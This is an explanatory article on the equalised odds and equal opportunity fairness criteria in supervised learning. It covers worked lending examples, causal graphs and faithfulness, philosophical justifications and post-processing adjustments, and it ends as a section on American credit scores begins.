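# Equality of opportunity in supervised learning: equalised odds, equal opportunity, and what they cannot show when the causal structure is unknown

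## Background: prediction, protected groups and causal graphs

Equality of opportunity in supervised learning is an approach to detecting discrimination in predictive models by comparing how often a model errs for different groups, such as men and women. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed two tests, equalised odds and equal opportunity, and a way to adjust an existing model so that it passes them. They also proved that two situations with different causal structures can produce identical data, so no test that uses only the outcomes, the groups and the predictions can distinguish them.

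By 2016, lenders and courts were using predictive scores to guide decisions. In May 2014 a working group of the Obama administration argued that discrimination can be an unintended result of how people build and use big-data technologies, and a later White House report called for "equal opportunity by design" in areas such as credit scoring. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of more than 11,000 pretrial defendants. COMPAS is a program that predicts reoffending, and ProPublica reported that its error rates differed by race, which the program's maker disputed. ProPublica had neither the program's formula nor the exact features it used, as Baer, Gilbert and Wells recount in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019). It could compare only the predictions, the defendants' race and what the defendants later did. Outsiders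 who examine a commercial score often have the same limited information.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Supervised learning builds a prediction rule from past cases with known outcomes. For example, a lender may want to predict which applicants will repay a loan. For each past borrower, the lender has features X (income, credit history and so on), a protected attribute A, such as race or sex, and an outcome Y, which is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if they defaulted. A learning algorithm uses these records to produce a function that gives each new applicant a score R, higher for those more likely to repay. The lender then picks a threshold t, approves every applicant whose score exceeds it (the prediction Ŷ = 1) and refuses the rest (Ŷ = 0).

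The best threshold depends on the cost of lending to a defaulter and the cost of refusing a good borrower. Suppose R is the true probability of repayment. If the two costs are equal, the best threshold is 1/2. If lending to a defaulter costs four times as much as refusing a good borrower, the lender should approve only applicants with R above 4/5.

The following table uses invented data for 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. It includes outcomes even for the applicants the lender refused, which real lenders seldom learn.

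| | A = 0, repays | A = 0, defaults | A = 1, repays | A = 1, defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved (Ŷ = 1) | 480 | 120 | 240 | 60 |
| Refused (Ŷ = 0) | 120 | 280 | 160 | 540 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 400 | 600 |

Five rates follow from these counts.

| Rate | Meaning | A = 0 | A = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | share of the group that repays | 600/1,000 = 0.60 | 400/1,000 = 0.40 |
| Selection rate | share of the group that the lender approves | 600/1,000 = 0.60 | 300/1,000 = 0.30 |
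| True positive rate | share of repayers that the lender approves | 480/600 = 0.80 | 240/400 = 0.60 |
| False positive rate | share of defaulters that the lender approves | 120/400 = 0.30 | 60/600 = 0.10 |
| Precision | share of approved applicants who repay | 480/600 = 0.80 | 240/300 = 0.80 |

The true positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because they have the same numerator, the number of approved applicants who repay. The true positive rate divides it by the number of applicants who repay, and precision divides it by the number the lender approves. In this example, the two groups have the same precision but differ on every other measure.

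Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn in the textbook chapter *Classification* that people who build models of loan default commonly label default, the bad outcome, as the "positive" class. This swaps the meanings of false positive and false negative. In this report, Y = 1 is the favourable outcome unless the text says otherwise.

Moving the threshold changes the true positive rate and the false positive rate together. If the lender raises it and approvals in group 0 fall to 420 repayers and 40 defaulters, the true positive rate drops from 0.80 to 0.70 and the false positive rate from 0.30 to 0.10. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs for all possible thresholds, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical. It runs from (0, 0), where the lender refuses everyone, to (1, 1), where the lender approves everyone. A lender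 who ignored the score and approved each applicant with probability p would have both rates equal to p, a point on the diagonal, so a useful score has a curve above the diagonal. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen repayer has a higher score than a randomly chosen defaulter.

Each group has its own ROC curve. At a false positive rate of 0.10, the lender in the example approves 70% of repayers in group 0 and 60% in group 1, so the score separates repayers from defaulters better in group 0 at that rate.

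### Independence, demographic parity and calibration

Two events B and C are independent if learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. Formally, Pr(B and C) = Pr(B) × Pr(C). Two variables U and V are independent, written U ⊥ V, if this holds for every pair of their values. In the table, approval and group are dependent. Half of all applicants belong to group 0 and the lender approves 45% of all applicants, so under independence 22.5% of applicants would be approved members of group 0. The actual share is 600 out of 2,000, or 30%.

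Two variables U and V are conditionally independent given W, written U ⊥ V | W, if they are independent within each subpopulation that shares a value of W. Two variables can be dependent overall but independent within every subpopulation, or the reverse.

These symbols are enough to state the two main rivals of the tests that compare error rates. Demographic parity requires that groups receive favourable predictions at the same rate:

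Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1), or Ŷ ⊥ A.

The example violates it, with selection rates of 0.60 and 0.30. Some researchers use a looser version that requires the lower rate to be at least 80% of the higher, which they connect with an "80 percent rule" in discussions of American discrimination law. The example also fails this version, because its lower rate is only 50% of the higher.

Calibration within groups concerns what a score means. It requires that people with the same score have the same chance of repaying whatever their group:

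Pr(Y = 1 | R = r, A = 0) = Pr(Y = 1 | R = r, A = 1) for every score r, or Y ⊥ A | R.

A stricter version also requires that this chance equal r, so that 90% of the people with a score of 0.9 repay. Barocas and colleagues prove that any score meeting the first version can be relabelled to meet the stricter one. If a score of 700 goes with a 90% chance of repayment in both groups, for example, the lender can replace 700 with 0.9 and relabel every other score in the same way. The condition also applies to a yes-or-no prediction, where approval and refusal are the only two scores. In the table, 80% of approved applicants repay in each group, but among refused applicants the share is 30% in group 0 and about 23% in group 1, so the lender's decisions are not calibrated within groups.

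Ordinary training often yields calibration without anyone aiming for it. Learning algorithms are designed to approximate the probability of the outcome given all the features, and this probability is calibrated for any group that the features identify. When Barocas and colleagues trained a standard model to predict income from census data for California, Texas and Florida, its scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes.

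### Why deleting the protected attribute fails

Removing A from the data, which researchers call fairness through unawareness, fails to prevent discrimination because other features carry the same information. Hardt and colleagues call these features redundant encodings. Names and hair length are obvious examples, but Baer and colleagues point out that an algorithm can also partly infer a person's group from postcodes, language use and school grades.

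Many features that each reveal little about a person's group can together predict it accurately. If each feature takes the value 1 for 55% of one group and 45% of the other, and the features vary independently within each group, guessing a person's group from one feature succeeds 55% of the time. A majority vote over 101 features succeeds about 84% of the time, and over 401 about 98%. A browsing history contains many features of this sort. Barocas and colleagues give the example of visits to the website Pinterest, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States. If A helps to predict the outcome and the other features encode A well, a model trained without A computes nearly the same function as one trained with it.

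Small sets of hand-picked features may reveal little about the protected attribute A, but deleting A can still do harm because it is sometimes legitimately informative. For instance, the right medication can depend on race when race correlates with an underlying cause of how patients respond.

### Causal graphs

Rates and correlations do not show why two groups differ. A causal graph represents a hypothesis about the reason. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly causes the second. That is, changing the first can change the second when the other variables in the graph are held fixed. The arrows cannot form a loop.

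Suppose that group membership influences where people live, that neighbourhood influences income, and that income influences repayment:

A → neighbourhood → income → Y.

Neighbourhood and income are mediators here because A influences Y through them. A common cause has arrows to two variables, as in income ← parental wealth → savings. A collider is a variable that two arrows point to, as in income → approval ← collateral, where a lender weighs both.

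A mediator or a common cause produces a correlation between the variables it connects. Income and savings, for example, correlate because parental wealth raises both. Among people whose parents are equally wealthy, that source of correlation disappears. A collider produces a correlation between its causes only when we condition on it. Suppose that half of all applicants have a high income, that half have collateral, that the two are independent, and that the lender approves anyone who has at least one. Among approved applicants with a high income, half have collateral. Among approved applicants with a low income, all of them do, since otherwise the lender would have refused them. Income and collateral are therefore correlated among approved applicants, although they are independent among applicants as a whole.

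A path is any chain of arrows that joins two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Holding a set of variables S fixed blocks a path if S contains a mediator or common cause on it. A path is also blocked if it contains a collider that is not in S and does not influence anything in S. Paths that S does not block are open. Under the Markov condition, two variables are independent given S if S blocks every path between them. This condition holds when the graph includes every common cause of the variables in it.

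A causal graph has underlying structural equations, one for each variable. In the example, two of these are income = f(neighbourhood, U₁) and Y = g(income, U₂), where the U terms represent all unrecorded influences. The equations let us distinguish observing a variable from intervening on it, which means setting its value from outside. To model an intervention, we replace the variable's equation with the chosen value, which removes every arrow into the variable, and leave the other equations unchanged. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as do(X = x).

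Conditioning on a variable and intervening on it can give very different probabilities. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), Cheryl has a potassium deficiency one day in five. The deficiency can lead her to eat a banana and can cause a migraine, and it raises the probability of each from 0.1 to 0.9. Bananas have no effect on migraines. On days when Cheryl eats a banana, the probability of a migraine is about 0.65, against 0.12 on other days, because eating a banana is a sign of the deficiency. If a coin toss decides whether she eats one, the probability is 0.26 either way. In symbols, Pr(migraine | banana) ≈ 0.65 but Pr(migraine | do(banana)) = 0.26.

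### Why several graphs fit the same data

Anyone who has a causal graph can work out which independencies the data should contain. The reverse inference, from data to graph, is generally not unique. Consider income I, health H and repayment Y, and suppose that income and repayment are correlated but become independent once health is held fixed. Three graphs imply exactly this pattern:

- I → H → Y (money buys health, and healthy people keep up their payments);
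- I ← H → Y (health makes people both richer and more reliable);
- I ← H ← Y (repaying a loan improves health, which raises income).

No amount of data on these three variables alone can distinguish the first two graphs. Under the first graph, the joint probability is Pr(I) Pr(H | I) Pr(Y | H). Since Pr(I) Pr(H | I) = Pr(H) Pr(I | H), this equals Pr(H) Pr(I | H) Pr(Y | H), which is the factorisation under the second graph. The two graphs can therefore generate exactly the same distributions, but they imply different effects of interventions. Giving people money would raise repayment under the first graph and have no effect on it under the second.

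Graphs that imply the same independencies are Markov equivalent. *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* (Verma and Pearl, 1990) shows that two graphs are equivalent if and only if they join the same pairs of variables, ignoring direction, and have the same colliders whose two causes are not joined by an arrow. So I → H ← Y is not equivalent to any of the three graphs above. It implies that income and repayment are independent overall but dependent once health is held fixed. Knowledge from outside the data can narrow the choice further, and the most useful kind is the order of events in time, since a later event cannot cause an earlier one.

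Even inferring a class of equivalent graphs from data requires the faithfulness assumption, which is that every independence in the data follows from the graph. The Markov condition specifies which independencies a graph implies, but it does not exclude others that arise by coincidence, such as when effects happen to cancel.

The standard counterexample, due to Hesslow in 1976, appears with equations in *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020). Contraceptive pills (C) raise the risk of thrombosis (T) directly. They also prevent pregnancy (G), which itself raises the risk of thrombosis. With invented numbers, let

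G = −0.5C + U₁ and T = 0.4G + 0.2C + U₂.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives T = −0.2C + 0.4U₁ + 0.2C + U₂ = 0.4U₁ + U₂. The pill terms cancel, so C and T are independent even though two causal paths connect them. They become dependent when pregnancy is held fixed. This is the pattern a collider produces, so an analyst who assumed faithfulness would infer C → G ← T, in which thrombosis causes pregnancy and the pill has no effect on thrombosis. The analyst could not detect this mistake from data on these three variables.

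For linear equations, the faithfulness assumption is safe if the coefficients are drawn at random from a continuous range, because exact cancellation then has probability zero. But not all coefficients arise this way. Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026) argue in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* that cancellation is very likely in engineered and evolved systems, because control mechanisms exist to produce it. For example, one gene may affect another both directly and through a third gene that compensates, which keeps the second gene's activity steady when the first falters.

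Near-cancellation is also a problem, and it can occur without anyone arranging it. Soares, Koukorinis and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption*, describe a variable V₁ that affects V₂ with strength c, while a hidden common cause affects V₁ with strength a and V₂ with strength b. The covariance of V₁ and V₂ is then ab + c. If a = 0.5, b = 0.6 and c = −0.3, the covariance is zero and the two variables look unrelated, although an intervention that raised V₁ by one unit would lower V₂ by 0.3. If c = −0.29, the covariance is 0.01, and an analyst would need roughly 50,000 records for a correlation that weak to typically reach statistical significance at the 5% level. Values of c closer to −0.3 would require more records, so an analyst with any finite data set will be unable to distinguish some real effects of about this size from no effect.

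## What equalised odds and equal opportunity require

Predictions of repayment may differ between groups simply because repayment itself does. Equalised odds allows this kind of difference and no other. Hardt and colleagues define it as independence between the prediction and the protected attribute, given the outcome:

Ŷ ⊥ A | Y.

For a yes-or-no prediction and two groups, this amounts to two equations:

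- Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1), so the groups have the same true positive rate;
- Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 0), so they have the same false positive rate.

In a lending context, applicants who will repay have the same chance of approval whatever their group, and so do applicants who will default.

Equal opportunity requires only the first equation. It applies when one outcome is the "advantaged" one, such as repaying a loan or earning a promotion, and it does not constrain the model's predictions for people without that outcome.

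The lender in the earlier example failed both tests, with true positive rates of 0.80 and 0.60 and false positive rates of 0.30 and 0.10. Suppose it now sets a separate threshold for each group and gets these results:

| | A = 0 | A = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved | 420 of 600 | 280 of 400 |
| Defaulters approved | 40 of 400 | 120 of 600 |
| True positive rate | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| False positive rate | 0.10 | 0.20 |

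These decisions satisfy equal opportunity but violate equalised odds, because a defaulter in group 1 is twice as likely to get a loan as a defaulter in group 0.

### Scores and outcomes with more than two values

A score satisfies equalised odds if R ⊥ A | Y. This is equivalent to requiring that the groups have the same false positive rate and the same true positive rate at every threshold t. Their ROC curves must therefore coincide, but this alone is not enough. If the scores of repayers and defaulters in group 1 were distributed exactly as in group 0 but 50 points lower, the two curves would coincide, yet a cutoff of 620 would correspond to a different point on each.

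When the curves are identical, any rule that uses only the score, such as a cutoff, gives decisions that satisfy equalised odds. If the curves differ, a lender's decisions may still satisfy equalised odds at the cutoff it uses, but not at others.

Equalised odds also applies to outcomes with more than two values. If a lender records whether borrowers paid on time, paid late or defaulted, predictions must have the same distribution across groups within each of the three categories. If a model predicts income, the predicted incomes of people who earn $50,000 must have the same distribution in every group. Few people share an exact income, so an auditor has to pool nearby values or fit a statistical model. The paper defines equal opportunity only for yes-or-no predictions with a single advantaged outcome.

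### The case against demographic parity

Hardt and colleagues argue for their tests mainly by comparing them with demographic parity, which they consider flawed in two ways. Both objections come from earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues.

One objection to demographic parity is that a decision maker can satisfy it by choosing qualified people in one group and random people in another. This can happen without ill will when there is little training data on one group. Suppose the lender approves 500 applicants from each group. In group 0 it chooses well and approves 450 repayers and 50 defaulters. In group 1 it chooses at random and approves 200 repayers and 300 defaulters. Demographic parity holds, but the true positive rate is 0.75 in group 0 and 0.50 in group 1, and the false positive rate is 0.125 in group 0 and 0.50 in group 1, so equalised odds and equal opportunity both fail.

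Equal opportunity is still partly open to this objection. If the lender approved a random 75% of group 1, it would approve 75% of that group's repayers and so satisfy equal opportunity. It would also approve 75% of that group's defaulters, compared with 12.5% in group 0. Only equalised odds rules out this policy, because random selection makes a group's true and false positive rates equal and skilled selection does not.

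The other objection is that demographic parity rules out perfect prediction when base rates differ. A lender that approved exactly the people who will repay would approve 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1. To equalise these rates, the lender would have to make at least 200 mistakes among the 2,000 applicants, by approving defaulters in group 1, refusing repayers in group 0, or both.

This objection assumes that the recorded outcome reliably measures what matters. Demographic parity does not need such a measure, and *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) gives this as the reason why many legal and professional frameworks have adopted it. Demographic parity also has a moral defence. In *Relative notions of fairness*, another chapter of their textbook, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain that one can accept that individuals differ in ability and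 ambition but hold that these differences cancel out across groups. On that view, a gap in outcomes between groups is a sign that opportunities were unequal earlier.

A decision maker generally has to choose between the two criteria. If both groups have true positive rate T and false positive rate F, and their base rates are p₀ and p₁, their selection rates differ by

(T − F)(p₀ − p₁).

When base rates differ, this is zero only if T = F. Such a predictor is of little use, since it approves defaulters at the same rate as repayers (*Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning*, 2020).

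### Does the perfect predictor matter?

A perfect predictor always satisfies equalised odds, because if Ŷ = Y, every group has a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0. Hardt and colleagues add that the criterion becomes easier to satisfy as a predictor becomes more accurate, so that improving accuracy also promotes fairness.

Baer and colleagues object that this argument owes its appeal to yes-or-no classification. Most outcomes depend partly on chance, so no prediction can match Y exactly. The best achievable prediction is the part of the outcome that the features determine, which they call the signal, and it generally violates equalised odds.

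An invented example with incomes shows why. Suppose the predictable part of income is normally distributed in each group, with a mean of $40,000 in group 0 and $30,000 in group 1, and a standard deviation of $10,000 in both. Luck adds or subtracts an independent, normally distributed amount with a mean of zero and the same standard deviation. The best possible model predicts the predictable part for each person, but it fails the test. Among people who end up earning $50,000, its average prediction is $45,000 in group 0 and $40,000 in group 1, because those in group 1 owe more of their income to luck on average.

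The same problem arises with yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose a lender can divide applicants only into good risks, 80% of whom repay, and bad risks, 20% of whom repay. Good risks make up two-thirds of group 0 and one-third of group 1, so the base rates are again 0.60 and 0.40. If the lender approves all the good risks and none of the bad ones, it approves 89% of repayers in group 0 but only 67% in group 1. The false positive rates are 33% in group 0 and 11% in group 1. The rule therefore fails both equalised odds and equal opportunity, even though it treats applicants with the same chance of repaying alike and no rule using this information would make fewer mistakes.

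Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Error rates average over everyone in a group, including people far from the threshold, so they depend on the group's mix of risks as well as the threshold it faces. According to *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), a higher false positive rate in one group may therefore mean that the group faces a lower threshold or that it has a higher base rate. *With Malice Towards None* (2019) gives the example of Tay-Sachs disease, which is much more common among Ashkenazi Jewish infants than among non-Jewish infants. One would therefore expect a model to detect a smaller share of the cases among non-Jewish infants. Forcing the detection rates to be equal would conflict with accurate prediction for each group.

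The perfect-predictor argument still partly holds where chance plays a small part. If the standard deviation of luck in the income example fell to $5,000, the average predictions for people earning $50,000 would be $48,000 and $46,000, and the gap would shrink from $5,000 to $2,000. Barocas and colleagues make a related point about face recognition and language detection, where there is little inherent uncertainty and no difference in qualifications that might justify different treatment. Unequal error rates are easier to condemn there than in lending. But a more accurate model is not always closer to equalised odds, because a model that improves only for the majority can widen the gap in error rates.

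Baer and colleagues suggest replacing the outcome with the signal, so that people with the same signal would receive the same distribution of predictions whatever their group. The lender in the good-risk example would pass this test. In practice nobody knows the signal, so an auditor would have to use another model's estimate of it, which could be wrong.

### Who bears the cost of uncertainty

Hardt and colleagues' remaining argument is that equal opportunity gives a lender an incentive to improve its predictions. A profit-maximising lender that predicts poorly for a small group may refuse many members who would have repaid, because it cannot tell them apart from those who would default. Those applicants lose out on loans because of a model they cannot improve. Equal opportunity shifts some of the loss to the lender, which is able to improve the model.

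In the earlier example, a false positive rate of 0.10 in group 1 meant approving 240 repayers and 60 defaulters. To raise the true positive rate to 0.70, the lender approved 280 repayers and 120 defaulters, which added 40 good loans and 60 bad ones. If a bad loan costs four times as much as refusing a good borrower, this change leaves the lender worse off by the cost of refusing 200 good borrowers. Better data on group 1 might let the lender approve the same 280 repayers with only 60 defaulters, so the lender has a financial reason to collect that data.

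Equalised odds gives a stronger incentive. The lender cannot use its greater accuracy in one group until it can match that accuracy in the others, so poor data on even a small group reduce its profits across all its customers.

The argument depends on who ultimately pays. Barocas and colleagues note that a decision maker may pass the cost on to the people it decides about, for example by charging borrowers more. When Hardt and colleagues applied their criteria to American credit scores, they found that equalised odds made it slightly harder for non-defaulters in every group to get loans. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) questions whether equality is worth having when it leaves every group worse off. This objection applies less to equal opportunity because it does not require the lender to discard its better predictions about any group.

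Hardt and colleagues want the criteria to encourage people to collect features that relate to the outcome directly and not through group membership. Baer and colleagues give an example in which this works. An advertiser wants to find programmers, and being a programmer leads people to visit the website Stack Exchange. If gender makes no difference to how often programmers visit the site, or to how often other people do, predictions based on those visits satisfy equalised odds. But the feature in this example is an effect of the outcome. Most predictions are about future outcomes, so their features come before the outcome and cannot be effects of it.

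When features affect the outcome, equalised odds can rule out the use of information that is independent of the protected attribute. Suppose that interest rates do not vary with race but affect repayment, and that credit ratings also affect repayment and do vary with race. Repayment is a collider because both interest rates and credit ratings affect it. Among borrowers who repaid, interest rates will usually differ by race, since people with weak ratings were more likely to repay if their rates were low. A prediction based only on the interest rate would therefore satisfy demographic parity but fail equalised odds. Equalised odds creates an incentive to collect better data, but the data that would help may not exist.

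### Why the tests ignore the features

Hardt and colleagues call a property of a predictor oblivious if it depends only on the joint distribution of the outcome Y, the protected attribute A and either the prediction Ŷ or the score R. Equalised odds, equal opportunity, demographic parity and calibration within groups are all oblivious. Oblivious criteria are a subset of observational criteria, which may use any recorded variable, including the features.

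One reason for this restriction was that outsiders often cannot see a score's formula or features, as was the case for ProPublica with COMPAS. For yes-or-no variables, the joint distribution consists of only eight probabilities, which an auditor can estimate accurately if neither the groups nor the outcomes are too unbalanced.

The other reason, which applies even when the features are public, is that someone has to decide what they mean. A postcode may indicate local job prospects, or it may stand in for race, and the data do not show which. Dwork and colleagues had proposed treating similar people similarly, but this requires a measure of how similar two people are for the task, which is hard to specify. Hardt and colleagues used the outcome instead, which avoided both subjective interpretation of the features and causal assumptions about them.

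But very different practices can produce the same figures, as their proof about indistinguishable causal structures shows. In a simpler case, a lender that refuses everyone satisfies equalised odds, because its true and false positive rates are zero for every group. So does a lender that tosses a coin for each applicant. The tests also don't measure who applies. If a bank discouraged a random half of group 1 from applying, its error rates would stay the same, but Barocas and colleagues observe that nobody would call such a bank fair.

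Hardt and colleagues warn that passing their tests does not prove fairness and failing them does not prove unfairness. They recommend using the tests to find and measure possible problems, which domain experts should then investigate. The good-risk example shows why failing is not proof of unfairness. The gap of 22 percentage points in the true positive rate is a reason to look for a cause, and one possible cause is a single threshold applied to accurate estimates.

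### Equality of opportunity in political philosophy

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes equal true positive rates as a translation of the much older ideal of equal opportunity, as egalitarian philosophers such as John Rawls understood it. The connection depends on an assumption about what people deserve, which Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) set out formally in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*.

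Equality of opportunity can be formal or substantive. Formal equality opens positions to anyone with the relevant qualifications and forbids direct discrimination. In machine learning, it corresponds to deleting the protected attribute. Substantive equality also requires fair access to the qualifications themselves.

Economists who model the substantive ideal divide the influences on a person's life into circumstances, which the person is not accountable for, and "effort", meaning everything they are accountable for. On the Rawlsian version, people with the same effort should have the same prospects whatever their circumstances. The luck egalitarian version, which follows the economist John Roemer, allows that circumstances may affect effort too, and compares people by their rank within their own group.

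Heidari and colleagues illustrate the difference between the Rawlsian and luck egalitarian versions with an example in which years of education count as effort and gender as circumstance. Alice and Bob have five years each, Anna has three and Ben has seven. Under the Rawlsian version, Alice and Bob have the same job prospects. Under the luck egalitarian version, Alice has the same prospects as Ben, because she has the most education among the women and he has the most among the men, and Bob's prospects may be worse than Alice's.

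To apply this to predictions, Heidari and colleagues measure how much better or worse a person fares than they deserve. Let the benefit a person receives be Ŷ and the benefit they deserve be Y. A repayer whom the lender refuses then loses 1, a defaulter whom it approves gains 1, and everyone else gets exactly what they deserve. The Rawlsian condition is that equally deserving people face the same distribution of gains and losses in every group. Among people with the same Y, the gain Ŷ − Y has the same distribution across groups exactly when Ŷ does, and this is equalised odds. Other assumptions about desert lead to other criteria:

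| Criterion | Who is equally deserving | Version of equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | everyone | Rawlsian |
| Equalised odds | people with the same outcome Y | Rawlsian |
| Calibration of yes-or-no predictions | people with the same prediction Ŷ | luck egalitarian |

The assumption in the last row can be reasonable. For example, luck largely determines which drunk drivers cause accidents, so the law punishes them for the risk they create.

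So it is right to condition on the outcome if people with the same outcome are equally deserving, whatever led to it. This is doubtful in lending, where equalised odds treats someone who defaults after reckless spending the same as someone who defaults after losing a job in a regional recession. The Rawlsian version also requires that circumstances do not affect effort, but family wealth plainly affects repayment. Heidari and colleagues warn that recorded outcomes at best describe the present, which past injustice may have shaped. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) adds that mathematical definitions can hide such moral commitments from the people who apply them.

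The mapping also does not quite justify the name "equal opportunity", because it leads to equalised odds, and Hardt and colleagues gave that name to the weaker test. Barocas and colleagues read Rawls's principle as a demand on society's basic institutions, such as schools, and not on individual decisions. They consider demographic parity, rather than equalised odds, its nearest statistical counterpart, though a loose one. Their chapter, which Hardt co-wrote, describes equal error rates as the hardest of the main criteria to connect rigorously to any moral notion.

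The chapter links equal error rates to an intermediate view, on which decision makers should partly discount differences caused by past injustice. If ability and ambition average out across groups, a large gap in base rates suggests that circumstances beyond people's control contributed to it. A lender may then add to a group's disadvantage if it wrongly refuses a larger share of the people who would repay in that group than in others. This reasoning supports equal opportunity better than equalised odds, because wrongful refusals and undue leniency do not matter equally. In bail decisions, for example, the main concern is unequal detention of people who would not have reoffended. But the reasoning also assumes that ability and ambition average out, which nobody can check from outcomes, groups and predictions alone.

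## How a trained predictor is adjusted, and what that costs

A developer whose model fails equalised odds or equal opportunity can adjust its output without retraining it. Hardt and colleagues do this with a derived predictor, a new prediction Ỹ that depends only on the old output and the protected attribute, possibly with added randomness. The developer needs past cases that record the model's output, the person's group and the outcome to design the adjustment, but only the output and the group to apply it to a new applicant. Neither step uses the features, so a lender can adjust a score bought from another company without knowing the formula.

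### Adjusting yes-or-no predictions

Suppose the model only approves or refuses. In each group a, a derived predictor then has two settings: the probability p_a of keeping an approval and the probability q_a of turning a refusal into an approval. If the model's false positive rate in the group is F_a and its true positive rate is T_a, the new rates are

F̃_a = p_a F_a + q_a (1 − F_a)

T̃_a = p_a T_a + q_a (1 − T_a).

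The second equation, for example, counts the repayers who stay approved, plus those the model refused who now get a loan.

Refusing everyone in group a gives a false positive rate and true positive rate of (0, 0). Approving everyone gives (1, 1), keeping every decision gives (F_a, T_a), and reversing every decision gives (1 − F_a, 1 − T_a). All other settings are mixtures of these four, so the achievable points fill the parallelogram with these corners. Equalised odds requires both groups to be at the same point, which must lie in both parallelograms. Equal opportunity requires only that the groups have the same true positive rate.

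Finding the adjustment with the lowest expected loss from mistakes is a linear program, a problem in which both the quantity to minimise and the constraints are linear in the unknowns. With two groups, the unknowns are the four probabilities p₀, q₀, p₁ and q₁. The new rates and the expected loss are both linear in these probabilities.

For a worked example, take two groups of 1,000 applicants in which half of each group repays. The model is at (0.2, 0.8) in group 0 and at (0.4, 0.7) in group 1, so it is right about 80% of group 0 and 65% of group 1. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the program for equalised odds is to minimise

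F̃₀ + (1 − T̃₀) + F̃₁ + (1 − T̃₁)

subject to F̃₀ = F̃₁ and T̃₀ = T̃₁, with all four probabilities between 0 and 1.

Group 1's parallelogram, with corners (0, 0), (0.4, 0.7), (1, 1) and (0.6, 0.3), lies entirely inside group 0's. The best point in it is (0.4, 0.7), where group 1 already is. Group 1 therefore keeps its predictions, and group 0 has to move there:

0.2p₀ + 0.8q₀ = 0.4

0.8p₀ + 0.2q₀ = 0.7.

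The solution is p₀ = 0.8 and q₀ = 0.3, so the lender cancels a random 20% of group 0's approvals and approves a random 30% of the applicants the model refused in that group. Equal opportunity needs a smaller change. The lender cancels 12.5% of group 0's approvals and leaves the group's refusals alone, which moves group 0 to (0.175, 0.7).

| | Group 0 | Accuracy, group 0 | Group 1 | Accuracy, group 1 | Overall accuracy |
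|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | (0.2, 0.8) | 80% | (0.4, 0.7) | 65% | 72.5% |
| Equal opportunity | (0.175, 0.7) | 76.25% | (0.4, 0.7) | 65% | 70.6% |
| Equalised odds | (0.4, 0.7) | 65% | (0.4, 0.7) | 65% | 65% |

Group 1's predictions are the same in all three rows. Both adjustments close the gap entirely by making group 0's predictions worse.

The lender's best policy under each criterion depends on how much mistakes cost. Suppose that each good loan earns the lender one unit and each bad loan loses two. In group 0, the model approves 400 repayers and 100 defaulters, for a profit of 200. In group 1, it approves 350 repayers and 200 defaulters, for a loss of 50, so an unconstrained lender would refuse everyone in group 1. Under equalised odds, using the model at (0.4, 0.7) would lose 50 in each group, so the most profitable policy is to refuse all 2,000 applicants. Under equal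 opportunity, the lender does best by approving 350 repayers in each group. The 175 it earns in group 0 outweighs the 50 it loses in group 1, so it lends to both groups.

### Adjusting scores

A score contains more information than a yes-or-no prediction, so it gives the lender more ways to adjust decisions. The simplest method, a separate threshold for each group, is enough for equal opportunity. If each group's ROC curve is continuous, every true positive rate corresponds to some threshold in each group, so the lender only has to find the common rate with the lowest total cost.

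Equalised odds is harder to satisfy than equal opportunity because the groups must share a false positive rate as well as a true positive rate. Fixed thresholds achieve this only where the groups' ROC curves meet, and the curves may meet only at the two ends, where the lender refuses or approves everyone. Even if they also meet somewhere else, that point may be a poor trade-off between false positives and false negatives.

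Randomisation solves this problem by letting a group reach points below its own curve. The lender picks two thresholds for the group, approves everyone above the higher one, refuses everyone below the lower one, and approves those in between with a fixed probability. The resulting rates lie on the straight line between the two thresholds' points on the curve.

In the earlier lending example, separate thresholds put group 0 at (0.10, 0.70) and group 1 at (0.20, 0.70), which satisfied equal opportunity but not equalised odds. Suppose a strict threshold in group 0 would approve 366 of the 600 repayers and 20 of the 400 defaulters, and a lenient one would approve 528 repayers and 200 defaulters. If the lender approves everyone above the strict threshold and a random third of the applicants who score between the two, it approves 420 repayers and 80 defaulters on average. This moves group 0 to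 (0.20, 0.70), the same point as group 1, so equalised odds holds. Compared with the separate thresholds, the lender makes 40 more bad loans in group 0 and no more good ones in either group.

For each group, a lender can achieve any combination of false positive and true positive rates between the diagonal and that group's ROC curve, with any dents in the curve filled in by randomisation. Equalised odds requires the same combination for every group, so it must lie on or below every group's curve. At each false positive rate, the highest achievable true positive rate is therefore that of the group whose curve is lowest there. If the curves cross, the group that sets this limit depends on the false positive rate.

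### The cost for a lender using American credit scores

Hardt and colleagues measured these costs on 301,536 TransUnion TransRisk scores from 2003. They use these scores as an example of FICO scores, the standard American measure of creditworthiness. The scores run from 300 to 850. The protected attribute is race (Asian, black, Hispanic or non-Hispanic white). A person counts as a defaulter if they were at least 90 days late on any account in the following 18 to 24 months.

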